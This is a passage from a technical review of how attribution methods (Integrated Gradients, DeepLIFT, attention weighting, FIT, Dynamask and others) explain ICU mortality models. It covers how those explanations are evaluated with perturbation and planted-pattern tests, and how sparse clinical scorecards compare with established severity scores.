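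Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't always match. For example, suppose a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the patient's values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the input with value 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the patient's values. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They argued from a list of desirable properties that Integrated Gradients was the natural choice, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They provide four corrected sets of properties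 that single out Integrated Gradients among certain classes of methods.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replaces the many gradients with a single backward pass. It compares the value of every unit in the network with the unit's value for a reference record. A multiplier is the contribution of one unit's difference to another unit's difference, divided by the first difference, and multipliers combine from layer to layer like gradients:

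m(x→z) = Σ_y m(x→y) × m(y→z).

A network might add two signs of shock, each with a value of 1 when present, and cap the sum at 1, so that either sign alone raises the output from 0 to its maximum. For a patient with both signs, the gradient is zero, and removing either sign does not change the output. DeepLIFT compares this patient with a reference in which both signs are absent. The sum is 2 higher than in the reference and the output is 1 higher, so the multiplier is 0.5 and each sign receives a relevance score of 0.5.

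DeepLIFT computes attributions in a single backward pass, using a chain rule that is exact for gradients but does not hold in general for finite differences. Two networks that give identical outputs for every possible input can therefore have different DeepLIFT attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training might arrive at either network by chance, so the explanation would depend on a difference that has no effect on any patient's prediction.

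### Raw and gradient-weighted attention

Many recent networks contain attention layers, which combine information from different time steps by a weighted average, Σ_t a_t v_t, where v_t is the content of step *t* and the attention weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. One possible explanation of a prediction treats each weight as the importance of its time step. RETAIN, a network designed for medical records, has separate attention scores for time steps and for variables so that clinicians can interpret them in this way.

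An attention weight doesn't reflect what its time step contains. Suppose hour 3 has an attention weight of 0.8 but its contents contribute only 0.01 per unit of attention, while hour 40 has a weight of 0.2 and its contents contribute 1 per unit. Hour 3 ranks first by attention, but it adds only 0.008 to the output, while hour 40 adds 0.2.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, who wrote *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), multiply attention by its gradient. In its simplest form, the calculation for one layer is

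Ā = average over heads of max(0, A × ∂f/∂A),

where A is the table of attention weights and a head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel. The gradient of the output with respect to a_t in the example is v_t, so the products are 0.008 and 0.2, in the right order. The method then combines the tables from successive layers to trace the output back to the inputs. Because the formula sets negative products to zero, it hides time steps that lowered the predicted risk.

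In Fan and colleagues' comparison, gradient-weighted attention took about a fifteenth of the time of Integrated Gradients, but it works only for networks with attention. They therefore added an attention layer to StageNet, a recurrent network, with little effect on its accuracy. GIM, a related method from 2025, corrects for a side effect of requiring attention weights to add up to 1. When one weight falls, the others rise and partly compensate for the disturbance, so the gradient understates the importance of the disturbed step.

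### Methods built for time series

The methods described so far treat glucose at 10:00 and glucose at 11:00 as unrelated inputs. Methods designed for time series account for the order of the hours, and several measure things that a Shapley value does not.

FIT (Feature Importance in Time) measures how much of a change in the prediction a new observation can explain. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, define the score of an observation x at time *t* as

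I = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) − KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1, x}).

Here p_t is the prediction with all the data up to time *t*, p_{t−1} is the prediction before the new data arrived, and p_{t−1, x} is the prediction with x as the only new observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For yes-or-no predictions with risks *p* and *q*, it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

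Suppose that the lactate and blood pressure from the Shapley example arrive in the same hour and raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.7. The total shift is 1.03. With only the lactate, the risk would be 0.3, which leaves 0.34 of the shift unexplained, so lactate scores 0.69. Blood pressure scores 0.45. The scores total 1.14, which is more than the shift, so they rank the observations but don't divide the prediction between them. The sign of a score also doesn't show whether an observation raised or lowered the risk, because a result that explains a fall in risk scores positively too. A negative score means that the observation alone would have moved the prediction further from its final value. FIT can also score a group of observations, such as a panel of blood tests.

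WinIT extends FIT to delayed effects. It removes a variable for a window of several hours and measures the shift in a later prediction. It scores a single hour by comparing two windows that differ only in that hour. If removing lactate from hours 10 to 12 shifts the prediction by 0.5 and removing it from hours 11 and 12 shifts it by 0.2, hour 10 scores 0.3. WinIT removes one variable and keeps the rest, whereas FIT keeps one observation and removes the others from the same time, so their scores differ when two signs carry the same information. For the two signs of shock described above, FIT would score both high and WinIT would score both near zero.

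Dynamask learns a mask, a grid with a number between 0 and 1 for every variable in every hour. A 1 keeps the recorded value x and a 0 exchanges it for a replacement r, such as a moving average of the same series:

x̃ = m × x + (1 − m) × r.

In simplified form, the computer adjusts the mask to minimise

[f(x̃) − f(x)]² + λ_1 × (size of the mask) + λ_2 × (jumps in the mask from hour to hour).

The result is a small, fairly continuous set of cells that preserves the prediction. Like the LASSO penalty, this penalty favors keeping only one of two interchangeable inputs, so a cell outside the mask may still be informative.

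TimeSHAP makes Shapley values practical to compute by grouping time steps. It first searches for a point in the record before which the data contribute little, and combines all earlier steps into one group. If the first 36 of 48 hours are grouped, 13 players remain (the group and 12 single hours), which gives 8,192 subsets instead of about 281 trillion. The method then calculates values for time steps and for variables, and for a single variable at a single time step only where both are important.

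TimeX trains a surrogate network to imitate the original model using only the parts of the series that a mask lets through. Once trained, the surrogate can explain predictions for new patients without a new search for each one. Its explanations are faithful to the original model only to the extent that it reproduces that model's behaviour. TimeX++ and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) add an information bottleneck, which aims to keep what is informative about the prediction and discard the rest.

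Other recent work returns to gradients. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients scales every value in the record by the same factor, so it never tests what happens when the relation between one hour and the next is disrupted. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) keeps random stretches of the record at their real values while scaling the rest from zero, and averages the results. It draws a new random pattern at each point on the path from zero to the real record, so it needs about as much computation as the original method. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes predictions to learned patterns that span several variables and hours.

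Many of these methods assume a complete and regular series, which makes them hard to apply to clinical records. Yeo and colleagues adapted TimeX, TimeX++ and another mask method to irregular MIMIC records, but all three performed about as well as random scores. The researchers attributed this to the adaptations and excluded the three methods from their main comparison.

### What replaces a removed value

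A network trained on 76 inputs can't run on 75, so "removing" lactate means replacing its value with another number. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares seven ways of doing this for Shapley values alone. In an invented model where risk is 0.10 + 0.05 × lactate, a patient with a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L has a risk of 0.30. The table uses a median lactate of 2.2 mmol/L, taken from the Danish trauma patients in *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* (Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues, 2026).

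| Replacement | Lactate inserted | Risk afterwards | Attribution to lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Population median | 2.2 | 0.21 | +0.09 |
| Last observed value | 3.8 | 0.29 | +0.01 |
| Sampled plausible values | 3.5 on average | 0.275 | +0.025 |

The model and the patient are the same in every row, but the largest attribution is 20 times the smallest. Using the median as the baseline shows how far this patient differs from a typical one. Using the last observed value shows what the newest result added, which is little here because lactate was already high. Using values sampled conditionally on the patient's other measurements shows how much the result differs from what those measurements would predict. A baseline of zero has no clinical meaning because no living patient has a lactate of 0. The choice of baseline can also change the attribution's sign. With a lactate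 of 2.0, the attribution is +0.10 against zero and −0.01 against the median.

Standardisation shifts each variable to a mean of 0, so a zero then represents an average value. Millarch and colleagues fill gaps with zero for this reason and add a missingness mask. When an explanation method replaces a value with zero, the input represents a patient with an average result if the mask stays at 1, but a patient who was not tested if the mask is also set to 0. Yeo and colleagues found a similar distinction in their networks. A zero baseline measured the importance of having the observation, while a median baseline measured the importance of its value. They used the median because it gave more faithful explanations.

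Integrated Gradients can also miss an abnormal value that equals the baseline. If a patient has stopped passing urine, the urine output is 0, so with a baseline of 0 the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero and this alarming measurement receives no attribution. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where disease can appear as missing pressure. It proposes using a plausible healthy version of the same patient as the baseline, one that is close to the real record and has a neutral prediction. This baseline gave more faithful attributions on three medical imaging datasets. Using it in intensive care would first require a generator of plausible healthy records, and it is unclear what a healthy version of a ventilated patient would be.

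Replacing inputs one at a time can create patients who could not exist. If a patient has a blood pressure of 210/130 and the method changes only the systolic value to a median of 120, the systolic pressure is lower than the diastolic. Removing one coma scale column at a time can leave a patient with no verbal response category. The problem is less visible with filled-in values. The benchmark carries glucose values forward, so replacing one value can create a drop from 212 to 128 while the mask is 0, which can never occur in the data.

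The model was not trained on such records, so its outputs for them need not be sensible. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows the consequence with two invented models and a series in which the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second value. The other adds a term that equals zero whenever the fixed relation holds, so the two models agree on every record that can occur. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients nevertheless both give the first value an attribution of 0.00 for one model and 0.20 for the other. Glucose values carried forward to fill gaps have the same structure, with a multiple of 1. The paper treats the 0.20 as an error. It is one for a clinician, but a developer might want to know about the extra term, because it would start to affect predictions if the hospital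 changed how it fills gaps.

Sampling plausible values avoids most impossible patient records, but it can give credit to inputs that the model ignores. Suppose two inputs are always identical and the model uses only one. Knowing either input determines the other, so Shapley values based on conditional sampling split the credit equally between them. Inserting values independently gives all the credit to the input the model uses, but it creates impossible records. No replacement rule removes this conflict, so the choice depends on whether the reader wants to know what information was relevant or which inputs the model used.

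Plausible sampling also needs a second model. FIT trains a generator to predict the next hour's values, including how they vary together, and the generator's errors affect the scores. For sparse MIMIC records, Yeo and colleagues obtained better results for both FIT and WinIT by deleting observations than by generating replacements. Values already missing from the data cause a similar problem. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) considers hospitals that lack whole groups of variables. Filling these in before calculating Shapley values biased the results, with a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods that left them missing.

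### From hourly attributions to one ranking

An attribution method applied to one mortality prediction returns a grid with one number per variable per hour. If the model updates its prediction throughout the stay, each update has its own grid. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, explained a model of circulatory failure with 231 variables and 2,016 five-minute steps. Each grid has 465,696 cells, so a week in the ICU produces about 939 million numbers. In the two patients they examined, grids from gradient and removal methods changed greatly from one step to the next, although a patient's condition seldom changes much in five minutes. They found no clear rule for combining the grids.

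With one grid per patient, the usual global score for variable *j* is the average absolute attribution,

G_j = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t |φ_ijt|,

over N patients *i* and all hours *t*. Absolute values prevent a variable that raises the risk of some patients and lowers that of others from averaging out to zero. But like the TimeNet relevance scores, the average doesn't show the direction of an effect, and it loses the timing within the stay. Averaging also hides how the importance is spread. A variable that moves every prediction by 0.01 has the same score as one that moves 1% of predictions by 1.0, though a doctor treating that 1% would want to know.

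The score also depends on whether contributions are summed before or after taking absolute values. If lactate contributes +0.2 in one hour and −0.2 in the next, summing first gives 0 and taking absolute values first gives 0.4. The same choice arises for a variable with several columns, such as a value and its mask. Yeo and colleagues sum the signed parts of each observation before taking the absolute value, so opposing parts cancel.

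When variables are measured at different rates, the analyst must also decide whether to rank them by total attribution or by average attribution per measurement. If heart rate has 48 readings in a stay with an average absolute attribution of 0.01, and lactate has two readings with an average of 0.05, heart rate ranks higher by total (0.48 against 0.10) but lactate ranks higher per measurement. Millarch and colleagues average over measured cells only, which stops frequent charting from pushing a variable up the ranking. It also makes the results hard to compare with those for fixed characteristics, which have one value per patient. At one hour after first contact, age scores 0.171 and the coma scale 0.0484 per measurement, so four coma scale entries of average size would together outweigh age. The researchers' conclusion that fixed characteristics contributed most therefore depends partly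 on the choice to average attributions rather than sum them.

A developer can avoid aggregation by measuring global importance directly. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) describes TIME, a method related to permutation tests, which shuffle a variable's values between patients and measure how much worse the model performs. For each variable, TIME gives the overall importance, the window of hours on which the model relies most, and whether the order of values within that window matters. It therefore keeps some of the timing information that averaging over all hours loses. But like other forms of replacement, shuffling may create impossible combinations, such as one patient's systolic pressure with another's diastolic pressure.

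## Tests of whether an attribution is correct

Two attribution methods can give different answers for the same patient and model, and the patient's record doesn't show which, if either, is correct. Researchers check attributions in two ways. One is a perturbation test, in which they change the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. The other way is to compare the attribution with a known answer, such as a pattern they planted in artificial data or the measurement that triggered a hospital alert.

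### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

The most common perturbation scores come from research on text classifiers. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of such classifiers, defines two of them. If f(x) is the probability of the predicted class and r is the set of inputs with the highest attributions, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

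High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the removed inputs. Low sufficiency means those inputs alone nearly reproduce the prediction, so a good explanation has a low sufficiency score, despite the name. Both scores measure changes in the probability of the predicted class. For a patient with a 0.05 risk of death, that is the 0.95 probability of survival.

The scores also depend on how many inputs r contains. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages over several sizes:

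AOPC = [1 / (B + 1)] × Σ_k [ f(x) − f(x without r_k) ], for k = 0 to B.

*ERASER* removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the inputs, so B is 5. The set r_0 is empty. The table applies the formula to an invented patient whose predicted risk of death is 0.70.

| Share removed | Risk, highest attributions removed first | Drop | Risk, random order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
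| 1% | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| AOPC | | 0.24 | | 0.08 |

At the 10% level, comprehensiveness is 0.30. If the model gives a risk of 0.60 from the top 10% alone, sufficiency at that level is 0.10. The random order is needed for comparison because almost any network changes its output when half of the input data are removed.

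Some researchers measure the loss of accuracy instead. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 observations per patient that FIT ranked highest, which lowered the AUROC of a MIMIC-III mortality model by 0.133. This test is less direct, because a model may rely on an input that makes its predictions worse, and removing that input can raise AUROC even though the attribution was right.

### Six methods on MIMIC-IV

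Fan and colleagues compared six methods on three prediction tasks from MIMIC-IV: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained StageNet, a Transformer (a network built from attention layers) and StageNet with an added attention layer, giving nine model-task pairs, six with attention. They explained the model predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task and scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). For the invented patient above, the score at the 10% level would be 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27.

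The table shows in how many pairs each method had the higher score.

| Method | Against a random ranking | Against KernelSHAP | Against Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

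The most useful result in the table is that a random ranking beat LIME in three of the nine pairs and DeepLIFT in another three, so a developer who picks either method without testing it may get an explanation worse than chance. The order of the best methods is less certain. If two methods were equally good and each pair were a coin toss, a given one would win at least four of six pairs about 34% of the time and at least seven of nine about 9% of the time. The pairs also share patients and architectures, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

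The ranking of the methods depended on the architecture and the task. DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking three times, each time on a network with attention. GIM, designed for attention, came first only on a network without it. Gradient-weighted attention did poorly on the Transformer for length of stay. Fan and colleagues suggest that poor training was the cause, since this network was right only 24% of the time, compared with 58–59% for the other two. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a faithful method should also work on bad models, which developers use attributions to diagnose.

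KernelSHAP is also slow, and would take an estimated 300 hours to explain all 137,778 mortality cases. Fan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME but would still take more than 40 hours. Using fewer altered copies of each patient's data would shorten the KernelSHAP and LIME runs but make the explanations less faithful.

The inputs in this study were diagnosis codes and laboratory events, not the hourly series of the MIMIC-III benchmark. This could affect the results, because removing one diagnosis code still leaves an ordinary record, while altering one hour of a blood pressure series may produce a series unlike any in the training data. Yeo and colleagues' tests on 48-hour series, which are closer to the benchmark, give some support, since Integrated Gradients had a higher AOPC than TimeSHAP on all five networks.

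### The replacement value changes the score

A perturbation test must replace the inputs it removes with other values, a problem it shares with the attribution methods it tests. In an invented model, risk is 0.05 × lactate + 0.004 × heart rate. For a patient with a lactate of 5 and a heart rate of 90, one attribution method ranks heart rate first and another ranks lactate first. The table gives the comprehensiveness of each method's top input under two replacement rules. The medians are 2.2 for lactate and 85 for heart rate.

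| Replacement | Heart rate removed | Lactate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The test ranks heart rate as most important if it replaces values with zeros, but lactate if it replaces them with medians. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would also rank heart rate first, even though the patient's heart rate is nearly average, and would then score well on the test that uses zeros. A high score may therefore mean only that the method and the test share an assumption.

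Other replacements change the input too little to test an attribution. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), the paper that introduced Dynamask, replaced the observations ranked most important in a MIMIC mortality model with the patient's own average for that variable over 48 hours, and the predicted class rarely changed. If a patient's lactate is 8 throughout the stay, the average is also 8, so the replacement changes nothing and the test cannot detect that the model relies on lactate.

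Replacements can also be too strong. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) shows a case in which the probability of the predicted class falls from 1 to 0 after two replacements, whether they start with the most or the least relevant part of the series. The network's output collapses once the altered series no longer resembles the training data, so the explanation would look excellent if judged by comprehensiveness alone.

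A remedy is to run the test in both orders and compare the curves. The degradation score is

DS = (1/m) Σ_i (p_i, least relevant first − p_i, most relevant first),

where p_i is the probability of the predicted class after *i* replacements and *m* is their total number. It is near 0 when both curves collapse together, and it is negative when a method has the order backwards. Šimić and colleagues use a version that gives more weight to the first replacements, and combine it with a measure of how consistently the score is positive across samples.

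One study tested 23 rules for replacing input values, using 12 attribution methods and five network architectures, and found that none was best in every case. In its worked example, replacing values with the series average ranks Integrated Gradients first with a combined score of 0.45, ahead of feature ablation (removing inputs one by one) with 0.31. Replacing values with random noise ranks feature ablation first, by 0.049 to 0.045. The study recommends using several rules and weighting each resulting ranking by the square of its best score, which gives the noise ranking very little weight. This weighting protects against rules that destroy the series, but not against rules that share an assumption with an attribution method, since that combination also produces a high score.

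Averaging a test's score over all patients can hide differences between predicted classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found on four public non-medical datasets that perturbation tests often worked for one predicted class and not for another. They suspect that networks associate certain replacement values with a class. A mortality model might, for example, classify a record full of average values as a survivor's. Replacing values with averages would then lower the predicted risk for patients predicted to die, but change it little for those predicted to survive. If the degradation score were 0.6 for the first group and 0 for the second, and the first group made up 13.2% of patients, the average would be 0.08. A developer who saw only this average would reject a method that worked well for the patients at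 greatest risk. Reporting the score separately for each class avoids this.

Another test retrains the network on the altered data, so that the test inputs resemble the training inputs. *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the highest-ranked time points, sets the others to zero in both the training and test data, and retrains four architectures. High accuracy then indicates that the highest-ranked time points are informative. But the retrained networks are new models, so they may use time points that the original network did not use. They may also learn from the pattern of zeros, as ICU models learn from missingness masks.

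### Artificial data with planted answers

Researchers can decide where the signal is in artificial data. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes software that builds each series as x = n + f, where n is background such as random noise and f is a pattern that is zero outside a chosen window. The software records the window, and several scores measure how well the attributions match it. One score is the share of total attribution inside the window, which is 75% if the attributions sum to 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside.

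This makes it possible to check the perturbation tests themselves. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) added a level shift, pulse, wave or trend to 150 steps of noise. They trained two types of network to tell a weak pattern from a strong one, or a short one from a long one, and nearly all the networks were over 90% accurate. They then scored three attribution methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which blanks out parts of the series) by degradation score and by how well they located the pattern.

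The two scores had little to do with each other. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across the datasets and classes. The location score favoured the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score favoured the other class in six. For one network that distinguished weak from strong waves, with zeros as replacements, Integrated Gradients had these scores:

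| Class | Degradation score | Location score (0 = random, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak wave | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Strong wave | −0.07 | 0.26 |

The method is excellent for weak waves and useless for strong ones when judged by the degradation score. Its location score is mediocre for both, though slightly better for strong waves.

The location score isn't necessarily the correct one, because the researchers know where they put the pattern but not which part of it the network uses. A network may recognise a level shift from the step at its edge alone, and an attribution that highlights only the edge would then be faithful but score badly. Šimić and colleagues make this objection to synthetic tests in general. Baer adds that a network might use a shortcut, such as a difference in overall variance that the developer accidentally introduced between the classes.

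*Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* avoids the problem by constructing both the models and the data. Its artificial models use only chosen variables in chosen windows of hours, so an attribution to any other variable is wrong. The researchers also set whether the order of each variable's values matters. The datasets have 1,000 series each, with ten variables and 20 time steps. Constructing the models gives the cleanest test of faithfulness, but a method that passes on a small constructed model may still fail on a trained network with hundreds of units.

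A simpler check for trained networks is to replace the learned weights with random numbers, after which the attributions should no longer resemble the originals. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 methods this way on a network that detects atrial fibrillation in electrocardiograms, randomising one layer after another from the output backwards. For most methods, the correlation with the original attributions fell to about zero. Three methods, including plain gradients, retained some correlation even when every layer was random, so part of what they highlight comes from the shape of the heartbeat and not from anything the network learned. An attribution that passes this check can still be wrong, because the check only shows that it depends on the weights.

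### Agreement with the trigger of a later alert

Real hospital data occasionally include something close to the correct attribution. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) used records from a Brisbane hospital whose monitoring system raises a red flag when a patient deteriorates and stores the measurement that triggered the flag. The patients were on ordinary wards, not in intensive care. The models used vital signs, summaries such as their minimum and slope, age, gender and length of stay to predict a red flag within the next eight hours.

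For every correctly predicted flag, the researchers checked whether the input with the highest attribution was the measurement that later triggered the flag, or a summary of it. If several flags followed within the eight hours, they counted only the first. They tested SHAP on boosted decision trees and a neural network. They also tested Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers, on the same neural network.

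| Model and method | Agreement, all cases | Cases with an administrative variable on top | Agreement without those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, Deep Taylor | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

The last column follows from the other two, is consistent with the 75–80% that Brankovic and colleagues report, and accounts for most of the gap between the methods. SHAP on the trees agreed less often mainly because it ranked an administrative variable, chiefly length of stay, first in more than a third of cases, and length of stay can never trigger a flag. If the trees did rely on that variable, SHAP's attributions were correct in those cases and the 48% understates its faithfulness.

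Agreement of 75% is also hard to judge without knowing how often each vital sign triggers a flag. If low oxygen saturation triggered 70% of flags, a rule that always gave oxygen saturation as the reason would agree 70% of the time without using the model.

More fundamentally, an attribution is a claim about the model, which may not use the patient's trigger to make its prediction. A model might correctly predict a fall in blood pressure from a rising breathing rate six hours earlier. A faithful attribution would then rank breathing rate first and count as a miss, while an unfaithful one that ranked blood pressure first would count as a match. Agreement with the trigger therefore measures plausibility, unless researchers already know that the model uses the trigger.

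Plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely. *ERASER* includes a task in which a model reads a report of a clinical trial and predicts whether the treatment changed an outcome. For one network, attention weights matched the passages that doctors had marked far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). Yet removing the words with the most attention changed the prediction no more than removing random words did (comprehensiveness was about zero in both cases). Gradients barely matched the doctors' passages (0.016) but had a comprehensiveness of 0.046. Yeo and colleagues found a similar mismatch on ICU data. For one network, WinIT agreed best with a standard score of organ failure but had only half the AOPC of Integrated Gradients.

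Brankovic and colleagues regard the agreement as clinically relevant, and an explanation that points to the coming problem could help a nurse decide what to check first. But their comparison leaves out false alarms, which have no flag and therefore no trigger to compare the explanation with. It therefore cannot show whether explanations of false alarms differ from those of real ones.

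## Models that are sparse in clinical variables or concepts

The TimeNet classifiers can have 96% of their weights at zero and still use all 76 inputs, because LASSO removes weights individually. A clinician who wants a short explanation needs a model that depends on few variables or few medically meaningful patterns. Developers can change the penalty so that it removes whole variables, or build the model from parts that a doctor can read. They can also leave a trained network unchanged and translate its hidden representations into a limited set of concepts.

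### Penalties on whole variables

Group LASSO treats all the weights of one variable as a unit. If variable *j* has p_j weights, the penalty is

α Σ_j √p_j × ‖w_j‖, where ‖w_j‖ = √(w_j1² + w_j2² + … ).

The norm ‖w_j‖ measures the overall size of the variable's weights. The factor √p_j compensates for the norm tending to be larger by chance when a variable has more weights.

This penalty increases only slightly when a variable already in use gains a second weight. Suppose glucose already has one weight of 0.3. Raising another glucose weight from 0 to 0.1 increases the length of its weight vector only from 0.300 to 0.316, while giving an unused variable its first weight of 0.1 increases that variable's length by the full 0.1. Ordinary LASSO adds the same penalty in both cases.

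When the features are unrelated to each other, the solution has a simple form. If b_j is the list of weights that would fit best without a penalty, then

w_j = b_j × max(0, 1 − α√p_j / (2‖b_j‖)).

All the weights of a variable shrink by the same proportion, and they all become zero if ‖b_j‖ is at most α√p_j / 2. The table shows the results of applying this rule and the ordinary LASSO rule to an invented model with α = 0.2.

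| Variable | Weights without a penalty | LASSO | Group LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.50, 0.08 | 0.40, 0 | 0.36, 0.06 |
| Temperature | 0.12, 0.05 | 0.02, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both methods set two of the four weights to zero, so "50% sparsity" would describe either model, but the LASSO model still requires temperature measurements.

The developer has to decide what counts as one variable. In the TimeNet classifiers, the glucose values and the glucose mask together have 360 weights, while the 45 coma scale columns and their four masks have 8,820. If each of these sets of weights formed one group, the model would keep or drop the coma scale as a whole, and 45 columns would no longer be compared with one. A developer who wants to know whether the model uses the glucose level or the timing of the tests would instead put values and masks in separate groups.

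Like ordinary LASSO, group LASSO may keep only one of several correlated variables, so a variable's absence doesn't show that it is medically irrelevant. Grouping also doesn't make TimeNet's 180 summary numbers easier to interpret. α doesn't directly set the number of variables, so a developer who wants exactly ten has to try different values of α until ten remain.

### Scorecards with a fixed number of variables

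A developer can also set the number of variables directly. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) does this with GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that produces scorecards like those intensive care doctors have used since the 1980s. The doctor looks up the points for each measurement, adds them and reads off the risk of death.

The algorithm starts with 49 candidate variables from the first 24 hours, mostly the highest or lowest value of a vital sign or blood test. It splits each one into ranges and fits a logistic regression under two limits. One limit caps the number of nonzero weights, and the other caps the number of variables:

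Σ_j 1[w_j ≠ 0] ≤ γ,

where the bracket counts 1 if variable *j* has any nonzero weight. Finding the best whole-number weights under these limits is too slow to do exactly, so the algorithm first finds a good solution with decimal weights. It then swaps features in and out to collect other solutions that fit almost as well, and finally rounds the weights to whole numbers while checking the loss in fit. Training takes at most two hours on a laptop.

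In a published scorecard with 15 variables, a patient aged 78 gets 11 points for age. Mechanical ventilation adds 9, and a peak blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function) of 30 adds 5. A total of 50 points corresponds to a 12.7% risk of death, and 67 points to 50%. The model calculates risk from the sum of these points, so no attribution method is needed to explain a prediction. However, the effect of extra points on the risk depends on the patient's total. Ten extra points raise the risk from 3.1% to 8.6% for a patient who starts at 36, and from 29.8% to 58.0% for one who starts at 60.

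Because the scorecard was readable, Zhu and colleagues could also find and correct a fault. Without constraints, the algorithm gave patients with the lowest possible coma score, 3, a lower risk than patients with a score of 6. This pattern was really in the data, perhaps because many patients with a score of 3 were sedated, but it contradicts medical knowledge. The researchers required the risk to fall steadily as the coma score rises, and set similar rules for three other variables. On patients from other hospitals, the AUROC of the ten-variable scorecard rose slightly, from 0.840 to 0.844. These rules changed the model itself, so the scorecard still described it exactly.

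The table compares the scorecards with established severity scores. The researchers trained on MIMIC-III and also tested on eICU, a database from many other American hospitals.

| Score | Variables | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
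| APACHE IV | 142 | – | 0.871 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | – | 0.873 |

The eICU column is the fairer comparison, because the GroupFasterRisk scorecards were trained on patients from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-III. On eICU, GroupFasterRisk matches SAPS II with ten variables instead of 17, and with 40 variables it comes within 0.01 of APACHE, which uses 142. These counts slightly overstate how many variables GroupFasterRisk needs by comparison, because it counts the highest and lowest heart rate separately. APACHE has no result for MIMIC-III because the database lacks a usable reason for admission, a kind of gap that is more likely to affect a model with a long list of variables.

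The scorecards also predicted the number of deaths more accurately than the older scores. SAPS II predicted about twice as many deaths in MIMIC-III as occurred, while the 15-variable scorecard's prediction was within 1%. Before testing on eICU, however, the researchers adjusted the scorecards' risks using data from 2,000 eICU patients, so a hospital that adopts one should expect to make a similar adjustment.

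Even with only ten variables, scorecards performed worse when trained on too few patients. Those trained only on the 3,505 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis had an AUROC of 0.684 for septic patients in eICU, compared with 0.776 for the ten-variable scorecard trained on all patients.

### Summaries that learn their own time windows

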